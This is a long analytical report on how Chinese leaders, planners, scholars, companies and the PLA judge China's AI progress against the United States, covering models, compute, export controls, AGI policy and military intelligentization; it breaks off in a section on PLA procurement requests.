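# How China judges its AI progress against the United States, and what parity could mean for conflict

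## What AI parity means and who judges it in China

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat the balance between them as a question of national power. Chinese leaders, military officers, scholars and company heads publicly compare their country's AI with America's. The assessments Beijing acts on are secret, so foreign analysts try to reconstruct them from speeches, plans and think-tank papers. These assessments matter beyond technology policy because a government that expects to fall behind may have less reason to be patient than one that expects its position to improve.

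AI parity means rough equality with the United States, but the term means little unless it is clear what is being compared. Parity in model capability means the best Chinese systems do about as well as the best American ones on the same tasks. Parity in compute means China has access to about as much computing power for building and running AI systems. Parity in use means Chinese companies, public bodies and armed forces use AI about as widely and as well as their American counterparts.

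A country can be nearly level in one of these and well behind in another. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) puts the top American model 2.7 percent ahead of the top Chinese one in March 2026 on Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between competing answers. That same month, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), cited a Chinese state-backed estimate that cloud utilisation was about 28 percent in China and roughly 60 percent in the United States. Many businesses reach AI through the cloud, so China's lower utilisation is a handicap in AI use. But cloud utilisation is a crude measure, since cloud services carry much that is not AI, and other measures of use favour China. VandeHei (2026) notes in *Inside China's mind on AI* that more than half of the industrial robots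 installed worldwide in 2024 went to China.

### Models, chips and controls

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Today's frontier models answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, but a leading model can be overtaken within months. The leading American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) mostly sell access to their best models and keep the parameters, the numbers a model learns from data, private. Chinese developers more often publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, counts at least seven Chinese developers with advanced systems. Many American developers say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. The Chinese term translated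 as AGI is closer to "general-purpose AI", as the writer Johanna Costigan points out in the DigiChina collection, and stresses range of uses more than likeness to a human mind. An official in Beijing and an executive in San Francisco may therefore mean different things by AGI.

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Training a frontier model occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running it requires more chips as the number of users and automated tasks grows, so a country short of compute has to ration it for both training and use. China can import chips, rent them in foreign data centres or make its own. Domestic compute supply means the computing power China can add each year with chips made in China. Planners can also get more from the hardware already installed. Schaefer describes a national network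 meant to send work to underused data centres, and interprets it as a response to American restrictions.

A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design. Nvidia, the American firm whose chips dominate AI, has no chip factories of its own and relies mainly on TSMC in Taiwan. In China, Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC is the main foundry. Sherry Hsiao's *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that OpenAI also turned to TSMC for its first in-house chip. It adds that Chinese regulators are weighing a proposal to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign foundries for advanced chips.

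Export controls are US and allied rules limiting the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Sellers need a licence from the US Commerce Department for products that exceed its technical thresholds, and the department may refuse. The rules also cover many goods that foreign firms make with American technology, which is why TSMC has to follow them. The controls directly limit China's compute, and affect its models and use of AI only through the resulting shortage, after a delay.

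### Who plans

Several institutions judge China's position, and not all of them need the same information. The Politburo of the Communist Party, especially its Standing Committee under Xi Jinping, sets overall strategy. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns that strategy into programmes. Its National Development and Reform Commission drafts the five-year plans, and its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the relevant industries. These civilian planners appear to care most about putting AI to use. According to China Brief (2025), a periodical of the Jamestown Foundation, the State Council's "AI+" programme of August 2025 tied frontier models to industrial upgrading, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

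The armed forces answer to a separate chain of command. The Central Military Commission, which Xi also chairs, directs the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which is the Party's army rather than the cabinet's. PLA writers use the term "intelligentized warfare" for war in which AI shapes weapons, command and decisions. The PLA needs to know how its forces would fare against American ones, and chatbot rankings are little help in judging that.

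The Ministry of State Security handles intelligence and counter-intelligence. Its minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September 2026 that AI could serve "cognitive warfare against China" and threaten the country's political security, as VandeHei reports. The ministry has a research arm, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR). Garcia (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, identifies CICIR's main customer as the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, the Party body that steers foreign policy.

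University institutes and the companies themselves surround these bodies. Engineers at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Huawei probably know the size of the gap better than any official, but they do not make decisions about war or diplomacy. The companies' influence may be growing. Ben Murphy, a translator at Georgetown University, notes in the DigiChina collection that the newest five-year plan promises companies a larger part in decisions on major national technology projects. The state also influences the companies. In the same collection, Charles Sun of Yale describes how subsidies and state purchasing draw firms towards official goals before anyone orders them to comply.

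### How much each text reveals

Analysts of Chinese politics have long sorted public texts by rank. Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst, held that the authority of a comment depends on "the place of the issuer in the institutional hierarchy". The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) applies this rule to the press. An editorial in the *People's Daily* carries the authority of the Party's Central Committee, while the *Global Times*, a combative tabloid that foreign reporters often quote, carries very little.

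Authority and candour are different things, however. A foreign ministry statement is fully official, and its drafters wrote it to have an effect on foreigners. For the narrower purpose of learning what leaders believe, a reasonable order runs as follows, from most revealing to least:

1. Leaders' speeches to Party audiences, and documents that the Party circulates among its own officials. Nadège Rolland, a scholar of Chinese strategy, told Strategic Translation that what the Party says to itself is "a sort of a sanctified scripture", though sometimes a vague one.
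2. Plans and decisions of the Central Committee and the State Council. They commit money and careers, so they show priorities well. They show much less about how leaders rate the rival.
3. Assessments by institutes that serve the leadership directly, such as CICIR.
4. Ministry statements and *People's Daily* editorials, which establish the official position and the impression that Beijing wishes to make.
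5. Articles by officers and scholars under their own names. These mark out what one may argue in public, and some of their writers advise people in power.
6. Interviews with company heads, and commentary in commercial newspapers. A chief executive may know a great deal about chips, but has investors, customers and regulators to please.

The order is a rule of thumb, and some individual cases don't fit it well. On 13 May 2026, the day President Donald Trump landed in Beijing for a summit, CICIR published a report that described relations with the United States as a "strategic stalemate". Mao Zedong used the phrase for the middle phase of a long war, in which the weaker side gathers strength. Garcia, who teaches at the US Army War College, compared the report's English and Chinese versions. The English version describes struggle as a tool for cooperation. The Chinese version uses the phrase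 "seeking cooperation through struggle", which Party readers would recognise as doctrine, so someone who read only the English would miss the theory behind the report's conclusion.

Garcia goes further and calls the report the official assessment, which is harder to accept because neither Xi nor the foreign ministry repeated the phrase in the following weeks. Garcia takes this silence as a sign that the idea belongs to internal analysis, but it is equally consistent with leaders not having adopted the idea. The report is good evidence of what the security establishment thinks, but weaker evidence of what Xi thinks.

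Texts that Chinese institutes publish in English need similar care. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) opens with a call for the two powers to work together, as one would expect of a paper for foreign readers, whatever its authors privately think. Agreement among published writers also does not prove that officials agree. A Brookings guide warns against treating Chinese debate on charged political subjects as monolithic, even under censorship.

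### Chronology

- 20 July 2017: The State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives three goals: to keep pace with advanced world levels by 2020, to lead in some technologies by 2025, and to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The drafters admitted a gap with developed countries, including in high-end chips.
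- 7 October 2022: The US Commerce Department imposed broad controls on sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the tools for making them. Earlier measures had mostly singled out particular firms, such as Huawei.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, an open-weight model that reasons in written steps before it answers. It came close to OpenAI's best public model of that kind. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day.
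- 8 December 2025: Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. By late May 2026 Washington had reportedly approved about ten buyers, and Nvidia had delivered nothing, according to the Fudan analysis.
- March 2026: China issued its 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030. Martin Chorzempa, an economist writing in the DigiChina collection, counted 52 mentions of AI, against six in the plan of 2021.
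- 13–15 May 2026: Trump visited Beijing. The two governments agreed to start official talks on AI again, after a single round in Geneva in 2024. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists aircraft, beef and rare earths, and does not mention AI. Analysts in CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) thought Xi was trying to buy time and strategic space.
- July 2026: The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that narrowed the apparent gap with American frontier models and unsettled investors and officials in the United States.
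- Late September 2026: Xi visited Washington. The leaders created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) relates. Which incidents would qualify remained unclear, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

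Cooperation and restriction have both continued since then. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to block one remaining way for China to get compute, which was to use American chips remotely in data centres abroad, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Three days later Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen, but the dispute over chips remained unresolved. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

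### From a judgement to a choice

The size of the gap alone is not enough to draw conclusions about war or peace. A planner in Beijing first has to judge where China stands now in models, compute and use, and then forecast how the gap will change, because a six-month deficit that is shrinking calls for a different policy from one that is about to widen. The forecast can also differ by dimension, since Chinese models might keep pace for a while even as the chip shortage worsens.

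The planner must next estimate how much power AI would give a state. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that even AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would have to apply it to specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and it might sometimes fail to do so. The study lists five ways AGI could shift the balance of power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, political effects at home and abroad, and loss of control over the AI itself. Loss of control could hurt the leading state as much as the one behind. A planner who expects states to turn AI into power slowly and unevenly can accept a gap that would alarm a planner who expects AGI to decide everything.

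A government only then faces the choice of acting while the balance is tolerable, waiting for a better one, or trying to slow the other side. Outsiders mostly see the choice and have to infer the judgment behind it, which they can easily get wrong. The undelivered H200 chips are an example. Trump said in May that China had not approved the purchases because "they want to develop their own", which suggests confidence in domestic supply. The Fudan analysis puts more weight on the American terms, which require the chips to pass through the United States for testing and so raise fears of tampering. A government sure of its own chips might turn the H200 down, but so might one that expected to stay behind for years and did not trust the seller.

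## What Chinese leaders, scholars and companies say about the gap

The H200 episode could equally reflect confidence or worry in Beijing, and Chinese leaders have said too little in public to settle which. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, counts Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025 among the "precious few" statements on AI that come directly from him. Even for those remarks, Xinhua, the state news agency, released a summary rather than a transcript. Planners, scholars and company heads have said more, and they disagree about how far behind China is.

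### What Xi has admitted

About every six weeks, the Politburo invites an expert to lecture on a subject, and Xi speaks afterwards. The subject was AI on 31 October 2018 and 25 April 2025.

Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, lectured at the first session. According to the readout in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018), Xi called AI an "important strategic handhold" for China to gain the initiative in global technology competition. He wanted Chinese theorists to be among the leaders in the field and the core technologies to be "firmly grasped in our own hands". He briefly mentioned shortcomings but did not say what they were.

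By the second session, DeepSeek had released R1 and American chip controls had been in place for two and a half years. Xi credited the Party with a "comprehensive and systematic leap" in the country's AI strength. But he also acknowledged "shortcomings and weaknesses in basic theories and key core technologies" and told officials to "face up to the gaps", according to the English translation in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*. He named high-end chips and basic software as the technologies to master, and listed China's strengths as abundant data, a complete industrial system, many uses for AI and a huge market.

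So Xi sees China as weak in the inputs to AI and strong in the conditions for using it, or at least he wanted officials to see it that way. He gave no figure for the gap, made no forecast and did not name the United States, though he presumably had it in mind.

Xi's praise for China's leap in AI reflects well on the Party, and his talk of gaps makes officials work harder and justifies the spending. His general tone is therefore weak evidence of what he believes. The specific items he listed are better evidence, because he would be unlikely to put chips first if he thought China had solved its chip problem.

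Readers who rely on English translations can easily miss the admission. Ben Murphy of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the same readout, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), within two days. His version lacks the sentence on shortcomings and goes straight from the leap to an instruction to "face disparities head-on". The reason is unclear, but the omission seems more likely to be accidental than deliberate. The translations also differ on Xi's aim, which is to "gain an advantage" in one and to "win superiority" in the other. The Chinese phrase, *yingde youshi*, can mean either, but an American official would probably find the second more alarming.

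Specialists drew very different conclusions from this short text. In DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote that Chinese leaders probably see an "existential threat" in falling behind, and that they increasingly suspect Washington of racing to AGI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed since 2018. The readout doesn't mention large language models, agents or AGI, and Toner describes the lecturer, Zheng Nanning, as a specialist in computer vision and pattern recognition, which are not the fields now booming. Toner stays closer to the text. The readout doesn't mention American intentions either, so Triolo must be drawing on other evidence, though he may be right about the mood in Beijing.

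Xi addressed foreign delegations at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the month Kimi K3 was released. He did not claim that China had caught up (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and objected to "overstretching the national security concept", which is how Beijing usually describes export controls. He also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years. His silence about the gap means little, because he was presenting China as a supplier of AI to poorer countries, and neither boasting about overtaking America nor admitting that China lacks chips would have helped him.

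### Planners and the Party press

The 15th Five-Year Plan sets out work to address the weaknesses Xi listed. In Euclera's English translation, it puts integrated circuits first among the technologies that require "unconventional measures" and "decisive breakthroughs". It also calls for high-performance AI chips and the basic software to go with them.

They are more careful about computing power. Regions with suitable conditions may expand their capacity "moderately", and the very largest computing clusters get only feasibility studies. Government bodies are to buy computing as a service, companies are to lease it, and researchers are to find cheaper ways to train and run models. The planners seem to expect a shortage to last for some years. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium offers another explanation in DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), arguing that local governments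 had been building data centres to meet official targets, often without regard to demand or the power grid, and that Beijing wants to stop the waste. Schaefer also thinks the state can do little more to speed up chipmaking, which is now an engineering problem, but can do a good deal about badly used hardware.

The new plan's tone is more confident than its content. Several researchers noticed this, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). One of them, Meicen Sun, recalled that five years earlier Chinese science officials had mainly hoped not to fall too far behind the United States. Martin Chorzempa found military metaphors in the plan, including a call to "storm heavily fortified positions". Planners can believe that China is much closer to the United States than it was in 2021 and still expect a lack of chips to leave it short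 of computing power in 2030.

The boldest claims in a Party publication came a few weeks later, in *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026). They wrote it for *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, on behalf of the journal's economics editors and CCID, a research institute under the industry ministry. They place China in the "first tier" of AI powers and say the gap in model performance and training efficiency keeps narrowing, with China level or ahead in some fields. They also report that eight of the world's ten leading open-source models are Chinese, and that DeepSeek's V4 performs about as well as the best foreign models at less than one percent of the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

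They also claim that China has a "significant scale advantage" in computing power and data. For computing, they cite 42 clusters of ten thousand chips each and a national total of 1,882 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). This is the least convincing part of the article, because the passage gives no American figure for comparison. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, American companies have been building clusters with hundreds of thousands of chips. CCID also belongs to the ministry that oversees the industry, so it has an interest in making the industry look good.

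An article in the trade paper China Electronics News (2026) was much less optimistic on 7 August, after the release of Kimi K3. It said that China was still catching up in some advanced technologies and did not yet have enough computing power. The author was arguing for a wider AI+ programme and so had a reason to stress obstacles. Even so, an advantage in computing power in April is hard to reconcile with a shortage in August.

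The English version of the *Qiushi* article, which the newsletter Sinocism made with an AI translator and then edited, places China at a "critical window" for moving from running alongside to leading. That wording could mislead readers looking for signs of urgency. The word "window" comes from the translation, while the Chinese phrase, *guanjian jiyuqi*, means a key period of opportunity. Party writers have talked of periods of opportunity since the early 2000s, usually to encourage effort while conditions are good. Such periods also end, but the article does not suggest that this one is about to.

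### Scholars on stalemate and foreign markets

Some Chinese academics write more frankly than the Party press. In *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question*, a September 2025 essay for a regional policy review, Huang Ping calls the technical competition a stalemate. Huang teaches public policy at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. The English version of the essay comes from Sinification, a newsletter that translates Chinese policy debate.

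He reaches this conclusion by dividing the contest into three stages. From 2012 to 2019, American researchers and Nvidia laid the foundations of modern AI while Chinese companies followed and looked for uses. From 2020 to 2023, the United States had an absolute lead in both software and hardware, but the two countries began to take different paths. American companies added computing power to improve general models, while Chinese companies fitted AI into particular industries. In the third stage, which Huang dates from DeepSeek's V2 model in 2024, the Americans still have a clear lead in general models and chip design, but it is less than one generation of technology. Huang thinks neither side can dominate the other soon and expects a long contest over performance, cost and applications.

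The hardware part of this argument is shaky, because "the same generation" is a generous description of China's chips. Huang notes that Huawei's Ascend 910B reached about 90 percent of the performance of Nvidia's A100 when running models, but the A100 dates from 2020, and Nvidia had released two newer generations by the time he wrote.

According to Sinification's summary, Huang thinks China should "maintain approximate parity" by keeping pace in the most urgent areas, while the United States wants outright victory. The quoted wording is the editors', not Huang's, so it should be read with caution. He bases this position on his belief that China is weak at original breakthroughs, which he calls going from 0 to 1, and strong at improving and selling what already exists, going from 1 to 10. He would therefore have the government create demand for AI and spend less on basic research, and he warns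 against trying to make everything at home. The five-year plan that followed instead promises more basic research and more self-reliance.

Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, is more optimistic in *China's AI Strategy*, also from September 2025. He probably has better access to the government, as he often meets officials of the planning commission and of the foreign and industry ministries. He judges that the balance "still slightly favours the US, with China close behind". He does not expect American companies to turn this into a decisive lead, because they are counting on a sudden leap to superintelligence, and he suspects that progress may keep approaching that point without ever reaching it. He also thinks the American investment bubble will burst before 2030.

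Di thinks China urgently needs to win customers in third countries, which he expects to decide the contest. He wants Beijing to use subsidies, cheap finance and diplomatic pressure to get Chinese AI into as many of these countries as possible, "even at a loss if necessary". He compares the plan to Mao's strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside. Open-source models help because developers abroad can adopt them for free and build on them.

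Rebecca Arcesati of the German institute MERICS, who introduces the English version, objects that China may have its own AI bubble. Some of Di's evidence is also out of date. He mentions companies that found AI-written code less efficient than the work of human programmers, but that no longer holds for the coding agents of 2026. If he is wrong about the ceiling on AI, his patience about the technology itself is misplaced too.

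The Fudan analysis found a narrow American lead on Arena, which would fit Di's "slightly". But that lead is only in models, and the engineers who build them worry more about computing power.

### Companies on computing power

Lin Junyang, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated in January 2026 that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China. He was speaking at AGI-Next, a meeting of Chinese AI researchers in Beijing. He said American laboratories could spend a large part of their computing power on research for the next generation of models, while Chinese companies used most of theirs to serve existing customers. If he is right, China's shortage of computing power will do more harm later than it does now, because it limits the experiments needed to develop future models.

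The speakers also discussed how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin put the chance at no more than 20 percent and thought even that was optimistic. Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, thought the chances were good but named chipmaking equipment as the main obstacle. Both regard computing power as the constraint, but Yao is more hopeful that China will remove it.

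Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, warned at the same meeting that the gap might be widening. Companies that want chips, whether from Nvidia or through the state, have good reason to make such remarks. But Tang's warning is more credible than most, because Zhipu had sold shares to the public in Hong Kong that week and investors do not like to hear that a firm is falling behind.

Chief executives sound more optimistic when they are selling a vision to the market. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* reports that in September 2025 Alibaba's head, Wu Yongming, called AGI "a certainty" and named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Four months later Lin, Alibaba's leading model builder, told other engineers that Chinese companies had one chance in five at best.

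Praise for Chinese chips deserves similar caution. Charles Sun reports in the DigiChina collection that Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon processors before the five-year plan was final, because large public contracts in effect required it. The finance ministry has also proposed giving domestic products a 20 percent price advantage when officials compare bids. Companies seeking these contracts therefore have commercial reasons to call the chips good enough, regardless of their engineers' views.

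### Whether Beijing is pursuing AGI

Foreign analysts disagree about whether Beijing expects AGI to decide its contest with the United States. If it does, a gap of a few months in frontier models will alarm it much more.

The Jamestown Foundation cites government documents to argue that AGI has become central to Chinese policy. The State Council's 2017 plan already included theory for general AI among its research goals. In 2020 the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed a Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and in 2023 the city published measures for finding new paths to AGI. Anhui and Inner Mongolia held competitions, some with subsidies for the winners, and Shanghai invited work on five branches of AGI in April 2025. In August 2025 the AI+ programme set national targets. Jamestown concludes that the Party wants both to use AI, which brings in money and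 public support, and to invent better AI, which keeps China independent.

The evidence is solid at the local level but thinner at the national level. Jamestown acknowledges that Xi did not use the term AGI in 2018, but says his call for frontier research presupposed AGI. Much of its case for 2025 rests on passages about large models and software agents, which it calls "AGI-adjacent". The Chinese term for AGI is also broad, which further weakens the evidence. When industry officials spoke in June 2025 of coordinating "general large models" with industry-specific models, they probably meant ordinary models that do many jobs.

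Brookings finds that Chinese companies are competing to make models cheaper to run, to spread them around the world and to put them into cars, phones and robots. AGI comes up less often, with exceptions such as Wu and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that achieving AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. Beijing's behaviour offers some evidence for this. In the DigiChina discussion of Xi's 2025 session, Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, notes that after ChatGPT appeared, Beijing worked on widening access to computing power and data rather than concentrating its main resources on a few chosen AGI champions.

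But Brookings accepts that necessity partly explains China's focus on wide use. Chinese companies have less money and fewer chips, so they could not copy the American approach even if they wanted to. If Beijing prefers wide use, it will presumably still do so when chips are plentiful, but if it has only settled for wide use, it may adopt the American approach as soon as it has the money and chips. Public documents do not show which is true, and Beijing's behaviour during a shortage cannot show it either.

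The five-year plan contains support for each camp. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, which is hard to reconcile with Jamestown's longer history. The Politburo had gone nearly as far in April 2023, when a meeting readout urged attention to the development of general AI and to the risks. The plan mentions AGI only briefly, encouraging work on agents, robots and several other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Johanna Costigan points out that the government's 2026 work report left AGI out, and infers that officials see it as a longer-term goal.

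Costigan also thinks that this is as close as the plan comes to AGI, but another candidate is its proposal, in a box on brain science, to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". The proposal appears beside treatments for brain disease and far from the chapter on computing power, which suggests that it is a research project rather than the purpose of national AI policy.

CNAS describes China's approach as a "messy" and still-developing mix. It says AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese developers as it guides those in Silicon Valley, and may never do so. This account fits the documents best, partly because it is the most limited claim. It leaves open how Beijing would react if an American company clearly built AGI first, because a government that does not organise its own policy around AGI can still fear someone else's.

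### Silences, and the question of force

Both Politburo readouts mention a discussion among members, but neither includes what they said. The public has no way of knowing whether any of them doubted that China could catch up or thought that Xi had misjudged the Americans.

Censors do not appear to remove pessimism about China's technology. Huang complained in print of "blind" confidence among Chinese experts. His team had spent two years interviewing researchers and companies in southern and eastern China, and he reported that they rated the country's technology well below what the public supposes. Open criticism of the leadership's choices is much harder to find. Huang comes close when he warns against "technological nationalism", but he blames the public mood and some of his fellow experts, not the people who set the policy.

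The English record is also selective. DigiChina observes that Chinese official media gave much less detail about the 2018 session in English than in Chinese. Independent translators choose texts they expect to interest foreign readers, so an essay that recalls Mao or recommends parity is more likely to be translated than one on electricity prices for data centres. The translated debate therefore probably contains more talk of rivalry than the Chinese one.

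No link between AI parity and the timing of any use of force appears in these civilian texts, including the published accounts of Xi's two Politburo sessions, his Shanghai speech and the plan's chapters on AI and computing. Huang and Di describe a contest for national power, but they expect endurance and foreign markets to decide it. The AI+ programme's first deadline is in 2027, the same year as the PLA's centenary goal, which American officials often link to Taiwan. But the AI+ deadlines concern the use of AI in the economy and public services, and the matching date is not evidence that the two goals belong to one plan.

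Xi and the civilian planners have said nothing in public to support the view that Beijing is timing a war by the state of its AI. This silence is weak evidence that the two are unconnected, because a leader who intended to act when China drew level, or before it fell further behind, would keep that out of a Xinhua summary. But an analyst who holds that view has to argue from theory, military writing or secret intelligence.

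## How the Chinese military judges its position in AI

Chinese officers, defence engineers and military academics have published thousands of articles and commentaries on AI and war. They often write more frankly about weaknesses than civilian planners do, because they are writing in Chinese for other specialists. The main foreign studies of this literature stop at 2022, so much of the evidence for later years comes from what the armed forces have tried to buy.

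### Intelligentized warfare and the curve

The PLA plans its modernisation in three overlapping phases. Mechanization gives it modern ships, aircraft and vehicles, and informatization connects them through networks so they can share data. Intelligentization adds AI, which is supposed to help commanders make sense of the data, choose targets and direct uncrewed weapons. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) recounts that Xi told the PLA in 2017 to speed up intelligentization.

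Chinese strategists expect future wars to be contests between whole systems. For example, a sensor finds a ship, a network carries the ship's position to a command post, and the post assigns a missile. A force that loses the links between these steps could lose the battle even with most of its weapons intact. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes a PLA concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which AI helps find weak points in an enemy's system for the PLA to strike.

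Zhang and Meng's *Understanding the Cognitive Transformation of Intelligentized Warfare* describes how AI would change command. The military's newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, published it on 24 November 2026. People would make the qualitative judgements and machines would do the calculating. Algorithms would sift the sensor data within seconds, list possible plans, and estimate each plan's chance of success and likely losses. The commander would then pick a plan that is good enough for the time available, because the best plan keeps changing as the enemy reacts. Soldiers, drones and command posts would all interpret what they observe and share it, so the force could keep fighting after losing a headquarters.

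Some officers hope that this change will let China pass the United States. Liu Guozhi, a lieutenant general formerly of the Central Military Commission, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to "overtake on the curve". The phrase comes from motor racing, where a bend gives a slower car a chance to pass. The United States has decades more experience with aircraft carriers, stealth aircraft and submarines, and China would need a long time to match it. If AI made that experience count for less, the two countries would compete on more equal terms.

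But AI could also widen the leading country's advantage. An older analysis from the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, found that PLA strategists thought China was close to catching up with and overtaking the United States in AI, but also feared a "generational gap" between the two armed forces. They also don't think China can stay out of the contest. *Grasping the Timing and Momentum of Military Intelligentization* (2026), published in the *PLA Daily*, opens with Engels's remark that new technology forces changes in how armies fight, often against their commanders' will.

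None of this is settled doctrine. Bresnick found that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and had deliberately kept its definitions vague. The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (December 2025) still described the theory, doctrine and operational concepts as unfinished.

### What Chinese experts wrote up to 2022

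CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020) covered 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics at leading universities. These experts expected AI to make it easier to detect, track and hit military targets. They worried that the American AGM-158C, an AI-guided anti-ship missile, would help overwhelm Chinese air defences, and that American programs which automatically find and exploit software flaws would expose Chinese command systems.

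They tended to overestimate what the US military could do with AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of American spending and deployments. CSET compared this to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles, although the United States had more.

CSET judged the Chinese estimates against public reporting, and secret American programmes may have been further along. Estimates that were too high in 2020 could also be about right now. The United States has since used AI to help plan its air campaign against Iran, according to the Ukrainian news report *Chinese Military Confirms the Leading Role of Artificial Intelligence in Future Wars* (Sizov, 2026).

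*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025), a peer-reviewed article in the journal *International Affairs*, examines 140 articles from 1988 to 2022, including every article in China's largest academic database with both "intelligent" and "military" in its title. The earliest describes American software for military decisions and urges China to "have some sense of urgency". Chinese authors then showed little interest until 2015 and 2016. By then, the Pentagon had announced its "Third Offset", a plan to keep its military lead through new technology, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program had beaten a champion at the board game Go. The most cited of the 140 articles is about AlphaGo and its military uses.

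Writers throughout this literature treat the United States as both the standard of comparison and the model to copy. They mostly write about catching up and describe China's military AI as lagging. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA National Defence University gave the strongest reason for worry in 2016. He thought China could make up lost ground in mechanization by buying equipment and in informatization by taking its time, but he said of intelligentization, "Once we can’t catch up, we may never catch up", because a war might come first.

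Bresnick read 130 articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discussed barriers to military AI. Authors from the PLA and its academies wrote 20 of the 59, researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. The rest came from other or unknown institutions. Over three-quarters appeared in journals run by the military, the defence industry or other state bodies. *National Defense Technology* published nine and *Military Digest* published five.

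Most of these authors thought the United States was ahead. Researchers at a Tsinghua University laboratory wrote that Chinese military AI was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick considers an exaggeration. The authors complained about poor data, weak sensors, fragile communications, missing technical standards and inadequate testing. Many distrusted AI itself, because they could not explain or predict what it would do.

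Bresnick's method probably makes the mood look gloomier than it was. He chose the 59 articles because they discussed difficulties, so they cannot show how common pessimism is. He also counted recommendations as signs of weakness, which is reasonable because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. If an author writes that China should develop better underwater sensors, Bresnick infers that the present ones are poor. That will often be right, but armed forces also want better sensors when the ones they have are good.

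He reports a widespread hope of surpassing the United States, while *The US Factor* finds that Chinese authors concentrate on catching up. Both can be true if the hope is for the long term and the lag is in the present. An officer could also see AI as a weak spot and still think the overall military gap had narrowed. A report by the China Maritime Studies Institute of the US Naval War College found that Chinese analysts tended to agree that it had.

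All three studies of writing on military AI cover only work published before DeepSeek released R1, and nearly all the articles Bresnick reviewed predate the American chip controls of October 2022. The studies therefore describe how Chinese experts compared the two countries when American companies had a clear lead in large language models and the PLA could still buy advanced chips fairly easily. The experts' complaints about models and chips are more out of date than their complaints about data, testing and combat experience.

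### What the PLA has tried to buy

Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from January 2023 to December 2024. In these public notices, the PLA invites companies to bid for work. The researchers used keyword searches and a language model to find the notices in a larger set of procurement documents, translated them with a language model, and read a large subset themselves. They focused their analysis on command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting.

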